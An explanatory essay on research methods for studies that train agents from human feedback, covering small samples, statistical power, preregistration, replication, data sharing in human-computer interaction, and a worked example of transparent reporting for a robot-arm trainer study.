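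Human feedback can also train an AI better than synthetic feedback, which comes from a program standing in for a person. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), human feedback on simulated robots ranged from half as efficient as synthetic feedback to equally efficient, but it did significantly better on a four-legged robot called Ant. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this apparently gave it useful guidance that the official reward did not. However, each learning curve for human feedback comes from a single run, while the synthetic curves average five, so some of the differences could be due to the random seed. For two of the robots, an author gave the feedback.

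Switching between human and scripted preferences can affect some methods more than others. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) compares a new method with older ones using both kinds of preferences. The new method and one older method each performed about the same with either kind. Another older method did much worse with scripted preferences, which widened the new method's lead over it. The researchers concluded that the two kinds shouldn't be treated as interchangeable, and included the scripted results only for reference.

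Given this evidence, a small human study is far more useful than none, because it can reveal that a method fails badly when real people use it. But if agents seem to learn about as well from seven people as from a program, as R4's did with the robot arm, the study can't rule out that they learn moderately worse from people.

### Surveys of sample size

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning published between 2012 and 2024, leaving out work on language models. Only 22 of the entries in their table tested the method on people other than the authors. Four of these don't give the number of participants. In the other 18, it ranges from 4 to 143, with a median of 19. Only 41% of the studies with human participants included anyone who wasn't an expert.

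Samples are about as small in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use technology. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, examined every paper from the 2014 meeting of CHI, the field's main conference. The 465 papers contained 606 user studies, 46 of which did not report a sample size. Among the studies that did, the most common sample size was 12 and the median was 18. Seventy percent of them had fewer than 30 participants, though the largest used data from 916,000. Caine found similar medians in earlier surveys going back to 1983.

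Caine then excluded extreme values and compared designs. In-person experiments averaged 17 participants when everyone tried every condition and 26 when each condition was given to different people. She concludes that many quantitative studies are too small to find even large effects, since 17 people in the first design give a power of only 49%. That figure is correct for an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, which the usual guidelines call medium. For a large effect of 0.8, power would be about 87%. Her worry applies better to the second design, in which a study with two groups of 13 has only an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.8.

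Few researchers in these fields report how they chose their sample size. In *Have I Got the Power?*, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) looked at 68 experiments on human-robot interaction from two conferences and found only five papers with a power analysis, two of them done after the study. One of the other three needed up to 250 participants by its own calculation but had 49. In *Small, Medium, Large?*, Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier count that found a power analysis in 5 of 519 experimental papers at the CHI conference. They also cite their own review of security studies with software developers, in which 11 of the 20 studies that gave enough information to calculate power could not reliably detect even a large effect.

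A power analysis needs an expected effect size, and researchers with a new system often have nothing to base it on. To help, Ortloff and colleagues extracted effect sizes from 1,692 quantitative CHI papers published between 2019 and 2023 and grouped them by research area. Their collection is a useful description of what gets published, but using it to plan studies requires some caution. If researchers tend to publish significant results from small studies, the published effects will be too large, and new studies planned around them will again be too small.

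### What small studies do well

A sample of 12 is not a flaw in itself. Caine objects to reviewers who reject papers because the sample "is too small", as if there were a threshold at which a study becomes valid. Each additional participant makes a study somewhat more informative, with diminishing returns. Bartlett and colleagues agree that a study with low power can be worth running, for example when the people it concerns are hard to recruit. They ask researchers to report the power, explain why they couldn't find more participants, and word their conclusions accordingly.

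Small studies are especially good at finding common problems. If a fault affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants will run into it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A study with five participants has an 83% chance of exposing a fault that affects 30% of users, but only a 23% chance of exposing one that affects 5%. Sometimes one person is enough to expose a fault, as when the robot Nexi's only trainer ran into a tracking problem.

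People can also report things that a simulated teacher cannot. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compared people who judged an agent's actions with people who told it what to do. Those who gave instructions rated their own advice as more accurate and felt that the agent followed it better.

A study also needs few participants to show that something can happen. The nine trainers in Deep TAMER are enough to show that some people can train an agent to play Atari Bowling better than they can themselves.

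For comparisons, the best way to get more from a small sample is to have each person try both methods. If scores have a standard deviation σ under each method, and a person's two scores have correlation r, then the standard deviation of that person's difference is

σ × √(2 × (1 − r))

When people try both methods, the difference between each person's two scores varies less if the scores are strongly correlated. If the true effect is 0.8 standard deviations, a study that splits 18 people into two groups of nine has 36% power. A study in which nine people try both methods has 56% power if the correlation between their scores is 0.5, and 91% if it is 0.8. These figures assume that practice and fatigue from the first session don't affect the second.

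## The dispute over preregistration and replication in human-computer interaction

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) work with the same small samples and have the same freedom to choose which participants to exclude. They have argued for more than a decade about two remedies, preregistration and replication. Replication means running an earlier study again with new participants to see whether the result holds.

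### Rare replications and late hypotheses

Hornbæk, Sander and colleagues (2014), in *Is Once Enough?*, looked for replications in 891 papers published between 2008 and 2010 at the CHI conference and in three journals. Of the 429 papers that reported a quantitative experiment with users, 28 tried to confirm or extend an earlier finding. Three of these followed the original study as closely as possible, eight deliberately changed part of it, and 17 tested the finding with different measures and settings. When Hornbæk and colleagues wrote to the authors, 13 of the 23 who replied said they hadn't planned a replication, and most had wanted to present something new.

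Half of the 28 papers confirmed the earlier finding, and only three clearly failed to, but most of the papers compared little more than the direction of the two studies' results. One team repeated a classic experiment on how people read charts and called its result consistent with the original because the same factor was significant in both. Hornbæk and colleagues roughly estimated the effect at 0.13 standard deviations in the new study and at least 0.79 in the original.

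Cockburn, Gutwin and Dix (2018), in *HARK no more*, want HCI researchers to preregister experiments so that readers can rule out HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). Suppose a laboratory uses five unrelated measures to compare two equally good ways of training a robot. The chance that at least one measure shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If the difference turns up in the number of key presses, the researchers may write an introduction explaining why the new method ought to save key presses. Readers then see one prediction and one successful test. If the researchers had preregistered a different measure, readers could tell that this prediction came after the results.

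Few HCI researchers have taken this advice. *Apéritif*, a paper about software for writing preregistrations, found links to preregistrations in 32 of 2,874 CHI papers from 2018 to 2021. Chakravorti, Gautam and Rajtmajer (2025) interviewed 18 early-career HCI researchers in the United States for *Embracing Transparency*, and only two had ever preregistered a study. The obstacles they found included a lack of training, time and clear incentives.

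In *Crisis Ahead?*, Leichtmann and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument about user studies with robots. They reviewed nine meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and found that samples were usually small and effects mostly small to moderate. Significant results from such studies tend to be exaggerated, as the earlier power calculations showed.

The best example in support of replication comes from a team that retested its own finding. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (Spitale, Stower and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ullman and colleagues tested whether people trust a robot more when they are involved in its actions. Their first study had 42 participants and found a significant result. They then ran three larger studies, with 140, 200 and 396 participants, which did not reproduce most of the original results, and they concluded that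 their main finding had been a false positive. This is more persuasive than most failed replications because the researchers had no interest in discrediting the original. But Leichtmann and colleagues found only a handful of replications in the field, too few to estimate how often its results fail to replicate.

### What CHI authors share

Wacharamanotham, Eisenring and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency of CHI Research Artifacts*, asked researchers with CHI papers from 2018 and 2019 what they had made public. They sent 1,356 invitations and received 460 answers (34%). Of the 373 respondents whose work had produced data, 21% had shared raw data, 19% only processed data and 60% neither.

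These rates are probably too high, because people who share their data have more reason to answer a survey about sharing. Wacharamanotham and colleagues acknowledge this bias but think it was fairly small. Their own checks give some reason for doubt, since they looked for the material behind papers that eighteen first-year respondents had identified, and in six cases couldn't obtain material that the authors had described as shared.

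For a later audit, *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies*, Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues (2023) read the papers themselves instead of relying on authors' answers. They scored random samples of 118 papers from CHI 2017 and 127 from CHI 2022 on 45 criteria. According to Chakravorti and colleagues' summary, only 7% of the 2022 papers shared raw data and 17% shared processed data. The raw-data rate is a third of what the survey's respondents had reported a few years earlier, although the two studies may have counted differently. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues found that the 2022 sample did better than the 2017 sample on 18 criteria, and that the share of papers that included their interview questions rose from 2% to 25%.

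Sharing of data and code was no better at CHI PLAY, a sister conference on games. *Are You Open?* (Ballou, Warriar and Deterding, 2021) cites an audit in which fewer than 5% of the conference's papers came with open data and none with analysis code.

Sharing data and code doesn't always make results reproducible, either. *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) tried to regenerate the results of every CHI paper it could identify that had shared both its data and its analysis code, and fully succeeded with 49% of them. These papers were open to inspection, so the rate might well be lower among papers that weren't. Even a full success shows only that the same data give the same numbers, not whether a trainer's session was left out of the data.

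The survey's most common reasons for withholding data were participants' privacy and the lack of their permission, which can both be good reasons. *Putting Privacy to the Test* (2026) stresses that researchers can share data responsibly only after sufficient anonymization, and that many are unsure how to do it. But Wacharamanotham and colleagues also found four papers whose authors had cited privacy although the analysis needed no personal data, only data such as logs of website events and signals from input devices. Much the same is true of a trainer's key presses, though not of a video of the trainer's face.

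### Design research and disputed results

Some HCI researchers argue that reformers misunderstand the field's purpose. Yarosh, in *Review of Rethinking Statistical Analysis Methods for CHI*, describes running studies as a designer and asks whether all HCI researchers consider themselves scientists. Hornbæk and colleagues cite Newman's related argument that much HCI research offers radically new solutions. Researchers who keep changing the problem have little reason to revisit earlier findings.

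Many design projects, including Knox and colleagues' work with the robot Nexi, are meant to show that something is possible, and one working example is enough for that. But design researchers often go on to claim that their design beats an older one or that ordinary people can use it, and preregistration and replication still matter for those claims.

Greiffenhagen and Reeves (2013), in *Is replication important for HCI?*, doubt that even natural scientists routinely replicate each other's results. Drawing on sociological studies of laboratories, they argue that scientists repeat an experiment mainly when somebody disputes its result. A failed replication may not settle the dispute. In the 1970s controversy over gravitational-wave detectors, physicists needed to know that a detector worked before they could trust its findings, but they could judge whether it worked only by what it found.

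Trainer studies have a milder version of this problem. If a second laboratory can't teach a TAMER agent to play Tetris, its program may contain a mistake, its trainers may have had worse instructions, or the first laboratory may have been lucky. Detailed records of the original sessions help separate these explanations, so they are useful even on Greiffenhagen and Reeves's view, which distinguishes a study that others could repeat from one that others have repeated.

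Their practical advice is to state a reason for each replication, which reformers can accept. Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026) report in *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* that the organizers of the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security already ask for replications of influential findings and tell authors to explain why they chose to repeat the study.

In *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, Fischer (2020) objects to reform, responding to a guide to experiments with robots whose worked example has 64 participants per condition. A school class has 20 or 30 children, and many workplaces have fewer than 64 employees. Fischer argues that such standards would drive researchers out of real settings and into laboratories, where the volunteers are mostly students and staff with an interest in technology. Fischer adds that people and robots adapt to each other as they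 interact, so researchers often can't state a sensible hypothesis beforehand.

This is a good argument against a universal minimum sample size, but a weaker one against preregistration, which doesn't require a minimum. A researcher in a care home can register that nine residents will take part, that the analysis is exploratory and that the paper will describe all nine. Fischer adds that many laboratory findings would not hold with other people or tasks, so replicability should not be the priority. If that is right, researchers should claim much less from each laboratory study than they usually do.

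### Systems that change before anyone can repeat the study

Leichtmann and colleagues point out that the robots in these studies are often expensive prototypes that other laboratories can't obtain. People's experience with robots also changes, and someone who knows them only from films may react differently from someone who works beside one. An exact replication may therefore be impossible after a few years.

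Researchers in usable security, who study how people deal with things like phishing emails, treat change as a reason to repeat a study. Mack and colleagues searched 13 conferences for replications of user studies published between 2016 and 2025. They found only 24, none of them exact, and about two-thirds changed more than one aspect of the original. They also surveyed the authors, who commonly wanted to learn whether a result still held after people's understanding of the technology had changed.

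When a replication changes several things at once, a different result is hard to explain. If a laboratory repeats a 2009 trainer study with a new program, a new measure and a different kind of volunteer, and the agents do worse, nobody can tell which change caused it. Readers may not even know what changed, since Mack and colleagues had difficulty working this out from the papers.

Liang, Marriott and Purchase (2026), in *Beyond Advocacy*, offer a simple way to record the differences. Researchers label the experiment, the data, the participants and the analysis as identical, similar or different, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A study that reuses the original data has no choice of procedure or participants, so the 27 combinations with identical data reduce to three, leaving 57 distinct designs. The labels fit a repeat of the Deep TAMER bowling experiment well, but they fit less well when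 a laboratory replays old feedback with new random seeds, because the key presses are identical while the agents' scores are new.

Lost software may become less of an obstacle to replication, since *Revibing Code from Papers* (2026) presents a way to rebuild HCI systems from published papers. A rebuilt system can still behave differently from the original. Even public versions of one algorithm gave very different scores in Henderson and colleagues' experiments. Researchers should first check that a rebuilt system matches the original's published performance, as some of the teams in Hornbæk and colleagues' sample did. Otherwise, a replication may fail only because the copy is faulty.

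### Open data instead of a plan

Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, agrees that openness is necessary but thinks preregistration adds nothing to it. Preregistration lets readers compare what researchers did with what they had intended, which Rubin calls historical transparency. Rubin prefers contemporary transparency, which lets readers compare the analysis with other reasonable ones, planned or not. This requires researchers to explain their choices, publish their data and code, and show how the results change under alternative analyses.

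Rubin argues that when researchers plan one statistical test and use another, readers should ask whether the second test is a good one, which they can judge without knowing about the first. This is persuasive in some cases, such as the limit on reading speed that was missing from Liu and colleagues' preregistration. A reader with the data for everyone who finished could try a different limit, and would then have little need to know which limit came first.

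Rubin similarly argues that HARKing, or forming a hypothesis after seeing the result, doesn't matter if the hypothesis follows from established theory, and that readers can recognize a weak justification. This argument is strongest where theories make firm predictions, but Leichtmann and colleagues found that studies of people and robots often have little theory behind them. Without firm predictions, researchers could explain equally well why a new training method should need fewer key presses or more, so readers would struggle to spot an explanation written to fit the data.

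The argument is weakest when data are missing. Rubin gives the example of a researcher who tests 20 colors of jelly bean for a link with acne and reports only the result for green. Public data would expose the other 19 tests, although Rubin acknowledges that the researcher could delete the data from them. In a trainer study, data can be missing without anyone deleting them, because someone who goes home during the practice round may never have had a data file. An outsider who downloads 36 complete records can't tell that the laboratory recruited 60 people, but a registered plan to recruit 60 would give the outsider a reason to ask about the other 24.

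If preregistration reduces selective reporting, preregistered studies should find smaller effects. Vaccaro cites evidence from psychology that they do, and that they report more null results. But researchers choose whether to preregister, and those who do may be more careful in other ways, so preregistration may not be the cause of these differences. By contrast, van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared preregistered psychology studies with similar ones that were not preregistered and found no clear difference in effect sizes, though the preregistered studies tended to have larger samples.

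Researchers can also try many prompts and models before they write a plan, and the plan may not show it. Vaccaro proposes that researchers who preregister experiments on AI agents disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests. They would also specify the exact model, the full wording of every prompt and the rules for discarding refused or garbled answers.

Researchers need to report their pilot history even when they preregister a study. Suppose that one prompt in 20 makes a model show a human-like bias. A researcher who finds this prompt in a pilot can register it, collect fresh answers and confirm the bias every time. The fresh answers rule out luck, but readers can't know that the bias appears with only one prompt in 20 unless the researcher reports the other 19. Studies in which people judge debates between AI models need the same disclosure, because researchers can rewrite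 the debaters' instructions many times before judging begins.

### A reporting procedure for one trainer study

Suppose the block-stacking laboratory repeats its study with 60 new people and loses some of them at the same points as before. This time it combines a dated plan with open records. It uses the standard appendix that Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues propose in *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* for details that researchers often leave out for lack of space.

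Before recruiting anyone, the researchers post their plan, including fixed rules for excluding people. The first eight people are a pilot, and their data will not count. Everyone else will train the arm once with each method, and half will start with the new method. After training, each arm builds ten test towers of up to six blocks, and the main result is the difference in average height between the methods. The researchers will exclude a person only if the computer crashes during a session. If the arm gets stuck against the table, or the trainer hardly presses a key, the session still counts.

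Readers can detect post hoc exclusion by comparing preregistered exclusion rules with what the researchers did. Writing the rules might take a day, and the researchers also give up some freedom. If a rule turns out to be foolish, they have to admit it and report the result with and without it.

Of the 60 people, eight took part in the pilot, four left during practice and three had a session that crashed. The other 45 finished. The arm got stuck for two of them, both times with the new method, and seven hardly pressed a key. The laboratory publishes all these counts and states which method was running during each crash, so readers can judge whether one method caused more attrition.

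The laboratory also describes the participants before and after exclusions, a detail that Spitale and colleagues looked for in their review of 325 studies of children and robots. All this takes a few lines if somebody keeps count from the first day. Reconstructing the numbers a year later would be much harder.

The main graph has a line for each of the 45 trainers, joining their score with the old method to their score with the new one. Each score is the average of five runs, and the appendix lists all 450 runs. The trainer reacted to the agent in only one of the five runs. The other four replay the recorded key presses, so the laboratory labels them as replays.

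Readers can detect best-of-n reporting from the full list, because it shows all five runs behind each score. The main difficulty is protecting privacy. Before the first session, the researchers have to ask for permission to share the data, and they publish ages only in broad bands, because exact ages and occupations could identify someone in such a small group.

To track the number of attempts, the program logs each run when it starts, before anyone knows the result. The laboratory tries six settings of each method on the feedback from each of the eight pilot trainers, with five runs per setting for each trainer, and then fixes the best setting for each method. The log should therefore contain 480 tuning runs, 240 for each method.

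The log reveals unequal tuning and abandoned variants. Tuning the old method as thoroughly as the new one takes 200 more runs than using a single setting, which requires more computing time but no extra human time. Researchers can still run a private copy of the program, so the log depends on their honesty.

**Reanalysis under alternative exclusions.** Suppose the 36 trainers who had no problems gained an average of one block from the new method (standard deviation 2). The seven who hardly pressed a key lost an average of half a block (standard deviation 1.5), and the two with stuck arms lost three blocks each.

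| Trainers included | Number | Average gain in blocks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who finished (the planned analysis) | 45 | 0.59 | −0.04 to 1.22 |
| Without the stuck arms | 43 | 0.76 | 0.14 to 1.37 |
| Also without those who hardly pressed a key | 36 | 1.00 | 0.32 to 1.68 |
| Everyone who finished, plus the four who left during practice, counted as no gain | 49 | 0.54 | −0.04 to 1.12 |

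The old exclusions would have turned an uncertain gain of about 0.6 blocks into a significant gain of one block. The three crashes matter less, because even if each of the three people affected had gained or lost the maximum of six blocks, the average for all 52 people who took part after the pilot would be between 0.16 and 0.86.

There are three yes-or-no choices in the analysis: whether to include the stuck arms, the people who hardly pressed a key and the people who left early. The interval excludes zero in six of the eight possible analyses. The other two are the only ones that include both the stuck arms and the people who hardly pressed a key. The new method may have caused both kinds of failure, so the six analyses shouldn't outweigh the two just because there are more of them.

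The reanalysis takes little time once the data are in order, but the laboratory may lose an impressive headline. The plan should list the alternative analyses in advance, and the appendix should include all eight. Otherwise the researchers could run every version and publish only the ones that support their view.
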